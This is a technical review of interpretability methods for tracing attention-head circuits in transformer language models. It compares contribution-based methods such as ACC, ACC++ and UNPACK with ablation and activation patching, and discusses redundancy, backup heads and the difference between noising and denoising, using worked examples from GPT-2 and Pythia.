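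Franco and Crovella suggest a different role for 9.6, but another possible explanation is that later heads overcompensate. Removing the direct contribution of name-mover-like heads also slightly improved performance in the three smallest Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Holding all later components at their normal output during the local edit would help decide between these explanations. If performance still improved, the head's own output would be responsible. The global result is easier to explain, because it would follow if other heads rely on the same signals.

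### Finding the signals that make a head attend

The 2024 trace keeps upstream heads until they account for 70% of the total contribution, but the method doesn't establish that this is enough to explain why the later head attended. Franco and Crovella addressed this at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 with a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). Their poster on the method, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

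Softmax makes the search difficult because it isn't linear. They therefore replace the attention weight with relative attention, which is the chosen token's score minus the average score of its competitors:

$$\rho_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_{ik}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits into contributions just as a score does. Whenever a token's attention weight is above $1/n$, its relative attention is positive.

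If a token's weight is above $1/n$, the exponential of its score is larger than the average exponential over all $n$ tokens. That average is never smaller than the exponential of the average score, so the token's score must be above the average score. So if removing some signals reduces relative attention to zero, the weight can be no more than $1/n$, the token's share under uniform attention.

To select signals, ACC first finds the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the whole relative attention. It then divides those terms among the upstream components and keeps the smallest set of contributions that reaches the same total. Removing these contributions leaves no positive relative attention.

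The converse of this guarantee does not hold, so ACC can select more signals than necessary. Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. After the division by 8, the chosen token's score is 2, another token's is 5, and the other eight are 0. The chosen token's relative attention is still positive, at 1.44, but its weight is only 0.045, less than half of the uniform share. ACC would keep removing signals even though the head had already stopped attending to the token.

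The method found small subspaces. It didn't need a second prompt, and its circuits performed comparably to those from patching methods. Intervening on the signals also changed task performance. Franco and Crovella used the method to find what they call control signals, which send attention to an attention sink. On IOI prompts, these signals appeared at source tokens in GPT-2 and at receiving tokens in Gemma-2 2B.

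### ACC++ and the real attention weight

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced relative attention with the attention weight itself. For a chosen head and token pair, their method, ACC++, works as follows:

1. **List the candidates.** Each candidate is what one upstream component wrote along one singular vector. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500, from 118 components and 64 directions.
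2. **Calculate their contributions.** For each candidate, find how much it adds to the score of every token that the head could attend to.
3. **Rank them.** Scale all the scores up from zero, where attention is uniform, to their actual values, and add up each candidate's effect on the chosen token's weight along the way. This technique is called integrated gradients.
4. **Remove them in order.** Starting with the highest-ranked candidate, remove one at a time and recalculate the softmax, until the chosen token's weight falls below a threshold $\tau$.

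If candidate $c$ adds $C_{ck}$ to the score of token $k$, the third step gives it the value

$$\text{IG}_c = \frac{1}{8}\int_0^1 \alpha_j(t)\Big(C_{cj} - \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\,C_{ck}\Big)\,dt$$

where $j$ is the chosen token and $\alpha_k(t)$ is token $k$'s weight when the scores are at a fraction $t$ of their actual size. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token with what it adds on average to all tokens. A candidate that adds 6 to every score gets no credit, since it doesn't affect where the head attends.

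Franco and colleagues set $\tau$ to $k/n$, with $k = 2.5$ for IOI, so with 15 available tokens the weight has to fall below 0.17. They chose the range for $k$ from the distribution of attention weights and list the lack of a principled rule as a limitation. A lower $k$ produces larger circuits. They also fix the order of removal at the start, so the selected set is enough to stop the head from attending but may not be the smallest such set.

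The ACC++ experiments repeated the earlier ones on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Most signals now used a single singular vector. The circuits had fewer heads and edges than ACC's but matched published circuits about equally well, which suggests that many of the dropped edges were not needed to recover the known heads. Intervening on the selected signals changed IOI performance more than intervening on random ones.

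The signals also show where redundancy might come from. In prompts such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a similar signal at "Kelly", which a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Name-mover head 9.9 uses this signal to find the answer. If one of the four heads were deleted, the other three would still write it. Franco and colleagues treat such labels as only suggestive because another language model judged their quality.

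### Why the guarantee is local

Franco and Crovella describe ACC's signals as having "a provable causal relationship to attention patterns". The proof concerns a head's input, after the earlier layers have run. ACC++ searches the receiving token's vector and the source tokens' vectors separately, keeping one side unchanged while it removes signals from the other. Everything else in the residual stream keeps its value from the normal run. LayerNorm's divisor must also stay fixed, or the contributions would no longer add up to the score.

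The poster's condition, that the components "hadn't written" to the subspace, sounds like a global intervention. But if a component really hadn't written its signal, every layer between it and the later head would have received a different input. Suppose a head has 15 tokens to choose from, with a score of 5 for one of them, after the division by 8, and 0 for the rest:

| | Score | Attention weight |
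|---|---|---|
| Unmodified run | 5 | 0.91 |
| Signals worth 4.5 removed at the head's input | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Same signals never written, and a backup supplies 2 | 2.5 | 0.47 |

The local removal brings the weight below the threshold of 0.17, so ACC++ would correctly report that these signals explain the attention. After the global removal, the head still gives nearly half of its attention to the token. Both results can be right, because ACC++ identifies what the head used in this run, while the global test depends on what the model would have used instead.

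The guarantee also covers only the head's attention weight, not the answer, which depends on what the head copies and how later layers respond. The intervention experiments provide evidence about the answer, but they show an average effect on performance, so they don't extend the guarantee to each signal.

### Ranking components by their contributions

If contributions don't give the size of a global effect, they might still put components in the right order. Chen and colleagues tested this in the Pythia experiment mentioned earlier. Their method, UNPACK, traces credit backwards from the target token's logit through a single run. Separately from that credit, it gives an interaction score for each pair of components, and the experiment used these scores. For attention, the score measures how strongly component $c$ influences where a later head attends:

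$$\text{score}_{c} = \operatorname{std}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}_i^\top\,\Omega\,\mathbf{o}_{c,j}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The fraction is the component's contribution to the attention score of source token $j$, divided as in the softmax step. The interaction score is the standard deviation of this fraction across source tokens. If a component adds 6, after the division, to the attention scores of all three available tokens, its interaction score is 0. If it adds 6 to one and nothing to the others, its interaction score is 2.8. Adding −6 to one of them would also give 2.8, so the interaction score measures the size of the influence but not its direction. For later MLP layers, where a uniform shift does matter, UNPACK instead uses the length of the component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

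Chen and colleagues gave each component a single number by adding up its scores over all later heads and receiving positions in 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted the vector that the component wrote in a normal run from the input to every later attention layer, leaving the inputs to the MLP layers unchanged. A second test did the reverse. They measured the damage as the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, on 200 other sentences.

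These tests fall between a local and a global intervention. Every later attention layer loses the component at once, and later layers can respond to the changed attention outputs. But in the attention test, an MLP layer that normally erases the component still receives it and can still write its negative. The test also removes the component from the heads' queries and values, whereas the interaction score measures only its effect through keys. A perfect correlation was therefore unlikely.

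The table gives the rank correlations between score and damage, where 1 means the same order:

| Model size | Components tested | Attention, within layers | Attention, all layers | MLP, within layers | MLP, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 56 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 410 million | 116 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 1.4 billion | 116 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 156 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
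| 6.9 billion | 156 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The within-layer figures are averages of correlations computed separately for each layer. Chen and colleagues consider this the stricter test, because components in the same layer have the same later layers to influence. A correlation across layers could be strong partly because early components can influence more layers.

The researchers tested only five components per layer, so each of these correlations is coarse. With five items, swapping one neighbouring pair gives a correlation of 0.9, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.8. An average of 0.72 to 0.86 therefore means the order was mostly right, with a few misplaced neighbours. They also chose the five to cover the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than five components with similar scores.

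The comparison across layers may matter more for circuit tracing, because a head's upstream candidates come from many layers. In that comparison, the attention correlations were lower in the two largest models than in the two smallest.

### Layer 0 and the matched prompts

Interaction scores average over ordinary text, but circuit tracing is meant to identify the components that matter for one task. Chen and colleagues found that layer-0 heads received so much credit on IOI that including them moved the S-inhibition heads from first to third place, by median rank, among the inputs to the name-movers' queries.

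To find out whether this credit had anything to do with the task, they compared it with the credit on matched prompts, in which no name repeats. The table shows some upstream heads' average share of the credit on the two kinds of prompt:

| Later heads | Upstream head | IOI prompts | Matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-movers | 0.1 | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Name-movers | 8.6 (S-inhibition) | 1.5% | 0.6% |
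| S-inhibition | 0.11 | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| S-inhibition | 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Induction | 0.9 | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Induction | 4.11 (previous-token) | 2.9% | 0.5% |

The known circuit heads lost most of their credit when the repetition disappeared, while the layer-0 heads in the table kept theirs or gained some, which is why Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 heads to a bias term. On the IOI prompts alone, head 0.1 gets nearly nine times as much credit as 8.6 among the name-movers' inputs, but the two figures don't show which head's contribution depends on the task.

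A head with a constant contribution can still be necessary, because it acts as a bias, and removing a bias can do a lot of damage. Head 0.1 is also one of the duplicate-token heads in the published circuit, so it may do something specific to the task that its total credit doesn't reflect. For example, it could write a vector of similar size but different content when a name repeats.

Contributions and path patching therefore differ partly because they measure different things. Path patching compares a prompt with an altered version, so anything a head writes identically in both cancels out. A contribution from a single run includes that constant part. Comparing the matched prompts removes it, but sacrifices one of UNPACK's advantages, that tracing requires no second prompt.

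Some tasks have no suitable second prompt. Chen and colleagues give the example of the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Changing the first year changes which answers are correct, but the model still has to compare years.

On that task, the researchers could only leave out layer 0 and see whether the ranking improved. One published claim is that the MLP in layer 8 relies on six heads. The highest-ranked of the six had a median rank of 10 out of 74 components with layer 0 included, and 2 out of 60 without it. The other five ranked between 7th and 31st, so scoring the group by its best member overstates the agreement. Without matched prompts, the researchers also couldn't check whether the excluded layer-0 components behaved like a bias.

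### From a ranking to the size of an effect

Rank correlation depends on the order of the interaction scores and of the increases in perplexity, not on their sizes. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores and the increases each varied by a factor of ten thousand or more. The rank correlation would be the same whether doubling a score doubled the increase in perplexity or multiplied it by ten. So a researcher who finds that one component's score is twice another's can expect removing it to increase perplexity more, but can't say how much more.

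The edge tests in GPT-2 small have a similar limit. For edges into name-mover 10.0 through the "Mary" token, Franco and Crovella found a proportional relationship between attention score and performance with local ablations, which let the other layers keep receiving the original signal. This relationship generally disappeared with global ablations.

Contributions are therefore most useful for choosing which components to test. In the Pythia experiments, they ranked components within a layer well enough that a researcher would not have to ablate all of them. Given the layer-0 results, a researcher studying a particular task should also use a matched prompt where one exists. Chen and colleagues leave open whether contributions can identify a circuit without such a prompt.

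## Whether ablation and patching measure the true effect

Researchers usually check a contribution by ablating or patching part of the model and running it again, and they judge the contribution by the result. Some researchers who trace contributions in a single run object that ablation triggers self-repair and so measures a disturbed model, whereas a contribution describes the computation that actually took place. Those who favor interventions reply that a causal claim is about what would happen if something changed, which a single run doesn't show.

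### The case for a single run

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction backwards without any patching. Beginning with the final vector at the last token, they find the vectors that the model added together to produce it, keep those above an importance threshold, and repeat the step for each one they keep. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the sum of $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_m$, a term's importance is its share of the total proximity, where

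$$\text{proximity}(\mathbf{z}_j) = \max\big(\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert_1 - \lVert\mathbf{z}_j - \mathbf{y}\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (3, 1). Their proximities are 3, 2 and 0, so their importances are 60%, 40% and 0%. The third vector gets no credit even though the sum would be different without it, so an erasing component could drop out of the trace. The method also takes the attention weights as given, which means that it traces what heads copied but can't explain why they attended where they did.

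The method works on any text because it needs no second prompt, and it handled 50 IOI examples in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for a patching-based search. Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the second prompt. An earlier study of the greater-than task changed the first year to end in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the greater-than heads remained important on those prompts, since the model still has to avoid answering "00". The heads became less important when the year ended in 00.

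Franco and Crovella add that using a single forward pass avoids "the problems of self-repair after patching", and they credit Ferrando and Voita with the same argument. Their best example is the IOI circuit, where the name-movers supply nearly all of the logit difference in a normal run, yet ablating them barely lowers it. The contributions are therefore a better guide than the ablation to which heads produced "Mary".

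Traces from a single run also pass some causal tests. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, extracted a small set of attention routes in one pass, using 100 prompts for each combination of model and task. On IOI and induction, ablating those routes did much more damage than ablating the same number of random ones. However, doing more damage than random routes is a weak test, and showing the difference required ablations.

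### Why a causal claim needs a second run

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which an event E depends on C if E would occur given C and would not occur without C. A normal run of a model establishes only that E occurs given C.

If everything except one head's output stays fixed, we can calculate what an attention score would have been without that output. Franco and Crovella can fairly say, then, that each edge in their trace represents a "causal direct effect" on a score. Their later method also defines tracing by what would have happened without certain signals. The disagreement over ablation and patching is therefore less about what a cause is than about which other components may change when it is removed.

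Analyzing a single run avoids self-repair only by not measuring it. That helps when the question is what happened in that run, but someone who plans to disable a head also needs to know how the other heads would respond.

The complaint about second prompts also applies to Ferrando and Voita's own method. Their traces of IOI contained several heads that appeared almost every time but were not in the published circuit. Those heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results for prompts with three different names, much as matched prompts exposed the layer-0 heads in the previous section. Researchers studying a particular task therefore need to choose a comparison prompt, whichever method they use.

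Single-run tracing fits better with another theory of causation, which Mueller takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. In this theory, a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect. Contributions resemble such a quantity because they add up to the whole score. Mueller sees the same idea in Ferrando and Voita's work, but objects that similarity between vectors doesn't guarantee that a component matters causally. It is also unclear what quantity a transformer would conserve, because contributions to an attention score add up only within one head's calculation, and the softmax that follows doesn't preserve them.

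### Two causes of the same effect

Counterfactual tests are also known to miss some causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment and shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

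Both cases can arise in an attention head. Suppose a head has 15 tokens to choose from, all with a score of 0 unless an upstream head raises one of them. Two upstream heads can each add 5 points to the score of "Mary", measured after the division by 8. In the first case both do so. In the second, the second head writes only if the first head's output is missing. The table gives the resulting attention weight on "Mary":

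| Removed | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.914 |
| First head | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Second head | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Both heads | 0.067 | 0.067 |

In both cases, removing either head alone has little or no effect on the attention, while removing both nearly eliminates it. The heads' contributions differ between the cases. They are 5 and 5 under overdetermination, and 5 and 0 under preemption. The preemption values match the intuition that Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

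Mueller says that simple ablations would find the first cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That holds when the backup is partial, but when it is complete, as in the table, ablating the first head also changes nothing, so simple ablations miss both.

In 2024 Mueller noted that researchers had not yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, because parallel causes usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Edin and colleagues later found something close to it in attention heads, where they counted pairs of tokens with interchangeable information. Mueller worries more about bias, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, testing one component at a time will consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

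#### Chains of causes

Mueller also warns that the last step in a causal chain may not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before it. This warning applies more to traces than to ablations. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, head A may cause head B to attend to a token, and B may cause the answer, without the answer depending on A. Mueller expects this to happen often in neural networks, unless everything that A contributes has to pass through B.

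Still, Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links. An earlier study of Pythia-70M had found a feature that promotes the next item in a list, but its circuit included no features feeding into that one, because the method kept only components that affected the model's output. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the target. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Contributions to an attention score are similarly useful because they explain an intermediate step that a search based on the output can leave out.

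### Noising and denoising measure different effects

Activation patching has two directions, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that they estimate different quantities. Let $a$ be the normal prompt, $a'$ the altered one, and $M$ the component that a researcher patches. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the normal prompt when $M$ has the value it takes on the altered prompt. The two effects are

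$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is how much performance falls when only $M$ is altered. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is how much performance returns when only $M$ is restored. Terminology varies in this field, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what the paper calls the PIE. The difference between the two is the interaction effect:

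$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

An OR gate makes this concrete. Suppose the output is 1 if either $M$ or some other component $N$ carries a signal, and both carry it only on the normal prompt. Noising $M$ changes nothing, because $N$ still carries the signal, so the NIE is 0. Denoising $M$ raises the output from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1 and the interaction is −1. The table adds an AND gate, which needs both signals, and a plain sum:

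| Output | $Y(a)$ | $M$ noised | $M$ denoised | $Y(a')$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ OR $N$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $M$ AND $N$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $M + N$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

#### Why the interaction is hard to avoid

When a researcher patches a head, the rest of the residual stream keeps the values from the original prompt. That includes everything earlier layers wrote and the output of the other heads in the same layer. The patched output and this bypass then go through the same later layers, whose response to one usually depends on the other. The paper proves that

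$$\text{INT} = \boldsymbol{\delta}_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \boldsymbol{\delta}_B$$

where $\boldsymbol{\delta}_M$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_B$ are the changes in the component and in its bypass between the two prompts, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of the output's second derivatives, which measure how curved the later computation is. The interaction vanishes if the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the later layers simply add the two effects. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, and the later layers are nonlinear, so a real model rarely meets these conditions exactly.

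A contribution to an attention score has the same problem. In the earlier two-dimensional example, 4 of the 6 points that head A contributed depended on head D's output at the source token. Suppose that neither A nor D writes anything on the altered prompt and that nothing else differs. Noising A then lowers the score from 8 to 2, an effect of 6, while denoising A raises it from 2 to 4, an effect of 2. The difference is the 4-point interaction between A and D, all of which is included in A's contribution of 6.

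#### How much the rankings disagree

The researchers ranked all the attention heads in several models by average NIE and by average PIE. The agreement depended heavily on how similar the two prompts were:

| Task | Altered prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
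| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | A different first year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Very similar prompts can hide the heads a researcher wants to find, so using them isn't a general solution. If the two names swap places, one of them still repeats, so heads that detect repetition do much the same thing on both prompts. Noising would then leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. With three unrelated names, noising ranks one of those induction heads, 5.5, second.

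Tests on artificial models can miss the problem too. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component, so a method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### What each direction misses in the IOI circuit

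The interaction effects in GPT-2 small are large enough to change which heads look important. These are the averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the altered prompt contains three unrelated names:

| Head | Role | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | +0.294 | +2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −0.473 | +1.085 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +1.082 | +0.020 | +1.062 |
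| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | +0.544 | 0.000 | +0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 ranks first among the 144 heads under denoising but only 12th under noising, because the rest of the circuit makes up for most of its loss. The gap is larger for head 9.6, which ranks second under denoising even though noising it slightly improves the model's performance on the task. Franco and Crovella saw a similar improvement when they removed signals from 9.6's input. Later heads could have overcompensated in both experiments.

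Denoising works poorly for the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in its top 26, while denoising includes only one of them, head 5.5, in 19th place. On a prompt with three different names, the heads that would normally work with the restored signal have no repetition to process, so restoring one detector has almost no effect. A researcher who switched to denoising to solve the problem with head 9.9 would therefore miss most of the heads that signal which name to avoid.

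Averages over 1,000 pairs also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its average.

### Do the backup heads really back up the name-movers?

If the standard account of backup heads is right, ablating a backup should have a larger effect when the name-movers are missing. Like *Conditional Co-Ablation*, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* tests this by comparing each backup's effect with and without the name-movers, but it uses noising.

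For three of the four backups that behave like name-movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect changed by less than 0.02. The effect of the fourth, 10.6, grew by 0.10. The effect of 10.2, which copies both names, rose much more, from +0.05 to +0.31. The largest change was in 11.2, which attends more to the first "John". It hurt performance by 0.36 in the normal model but helped by 0.24 without the name-movers. The total growth across all eight backups is about 1.06, and 10.2 and 11.2 account for roughly four fifths of it.

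Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to contradict earlier ones. First, the earlier studies used mean or zero ablation, while the newer one inserted the output from a specific prompt with other names, which may give later heads a different signal to respond to. Second, Wang and colleagues looked for heads with a larger direct effect on the answer, whereas noising a backup head measures its total effect, including how every later component responds. Head 10.10 could add more to the logit of "Mary" after the ablation, but if layer 11 made up for the loss when 10.10 was noised, the direct effect of 10.10 would grow without its total effect growing.

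Both accounts may therefore be correct. The earlier experiments showed which heads supply more of the answer after the name-movers are ablated, while the newer one casts doubt on whether the model's output depends more on each of those heads. Applying both measures under a single type of ablation would show whether the results differ because of the measure or the type of ablation.

### Removing several components at once

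Joint ablation, the obvious remedy for redundancy, can also give results that are hard to interpret. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was noised, so noising them too recovered some of the loss. The importance of those 118 heads therefore depends, in sign as well as size, on the state of the circuit.

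The alternative is to ablate one group while holding later heads at their normal values. *Slaying the Hydra* used this method to rank the name-movers above their backups again. This is like asking whether Suzy's throw mattered given that Billy's rock never hit. The technique was less useful for finding whole circuits. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed worsened every measure for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task but worsened the other two measures.

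#### Redundancy in models that sort numbers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied how redundancy affects rankings of components in transformers with four layers of four heads. Some of the models learned to reverse lists of numbers and others to sort them. Ye ranked the components in two ways. One used the size of the gradient for each component's weights, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in those weights. The other used how much accuracy fell when Ye ablated the component and tested the model on lists longer than those in training. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with a correlation of 0.72, but poorly for sorting, at 0.27. In one of the ten sorting models the correlation was −0.18.

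On the sorting task, the components with large gradients but small ablation effects were mostly in the second layer. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict. The ratio compares the joint drop with the average single drop, so even two independent components would give a ratio of 2. The result also varied widely between models. In one, the single drop was 9 points and the joint drop only 14, which is no evidence of redundancy.

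Components that seemed unimportant when ablated one at a time turned out to be necessary as a group, and the gradient ranking had placed them near the top. Ye presents these results as a failure of gradients, but they are at least as much a failure of single ablation. The study doesn't test contributions to attention scores, and Ye deliberately left the query and key weights out of the gradient measure.

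#### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections by whether noising, denoising or both detect them. As in the table of gates above, noising can miss the inputs to an OR gate and denoising can miss those to an AND gate, but both detect the inputs to an ADDER gate, which is a plain sum. The researchers therefore find a circuit with each method, then label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

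To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but clearly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little. The gates also fit the published circuit, with OR gates almost always joining heads that have the same role and AND gates usually joining heads that have different roles.

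The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will appear only there and be mislabeled as AND connections, so Chen, Yang and colleagues compare circuits with equal numbers of connections. An OR label also doesn't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, since removing one cause can have no effect either because a second cause is already active or because an inactive backup takes over.

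Some relationships don't fit the scheme. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* finds positive interaction effects for both the duplicate-token heads and the negative name-movers, which would suggest AND gates. Noising an S-inhibition head makes the duplicate-token heads matter less, as an AND gate would, but it also reduces the harm that the negative name-movers do. Two heads can therefore have interactions of the same sign even though one helps the model and the other hurts it.

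### Which question each measurement answers

The preemption example with two upstream heads shows how much the measurements can differ for one head. The first head adds 5 points to the score of "Mary", and the second would add them if the first were missing. For noising and denoising, assume an altered prompt on which neither head writes anything.

| Measurement | Question | Result for the first head |
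|---|---|---|
| Contribution | How much of this score did the head supply in this run? | 5 points |
| Local edit | What if only the later head lost the signal? | Attention weight falls from 0.914 to 0.067 |
| Single ablation | What if the head's output were missing and everything later could respond? | No change |
| Joint ablation | What if the head and its backup were both missing? | Attention weight falls from 0.914 to 0.067 |
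| Noising | Is the head's normal output necessary when the rest of the model has the normal prompt? | No change |
| Denoising | Is the head's normal output sufficient when the rest of the model has the altered prompt? | Attention weight rises from 0.067 to 0.914 |

Only ablating both heads together shows that the second can compensate for the loss of the first, and a researcher has to suspect this before including the second head in the ablation.
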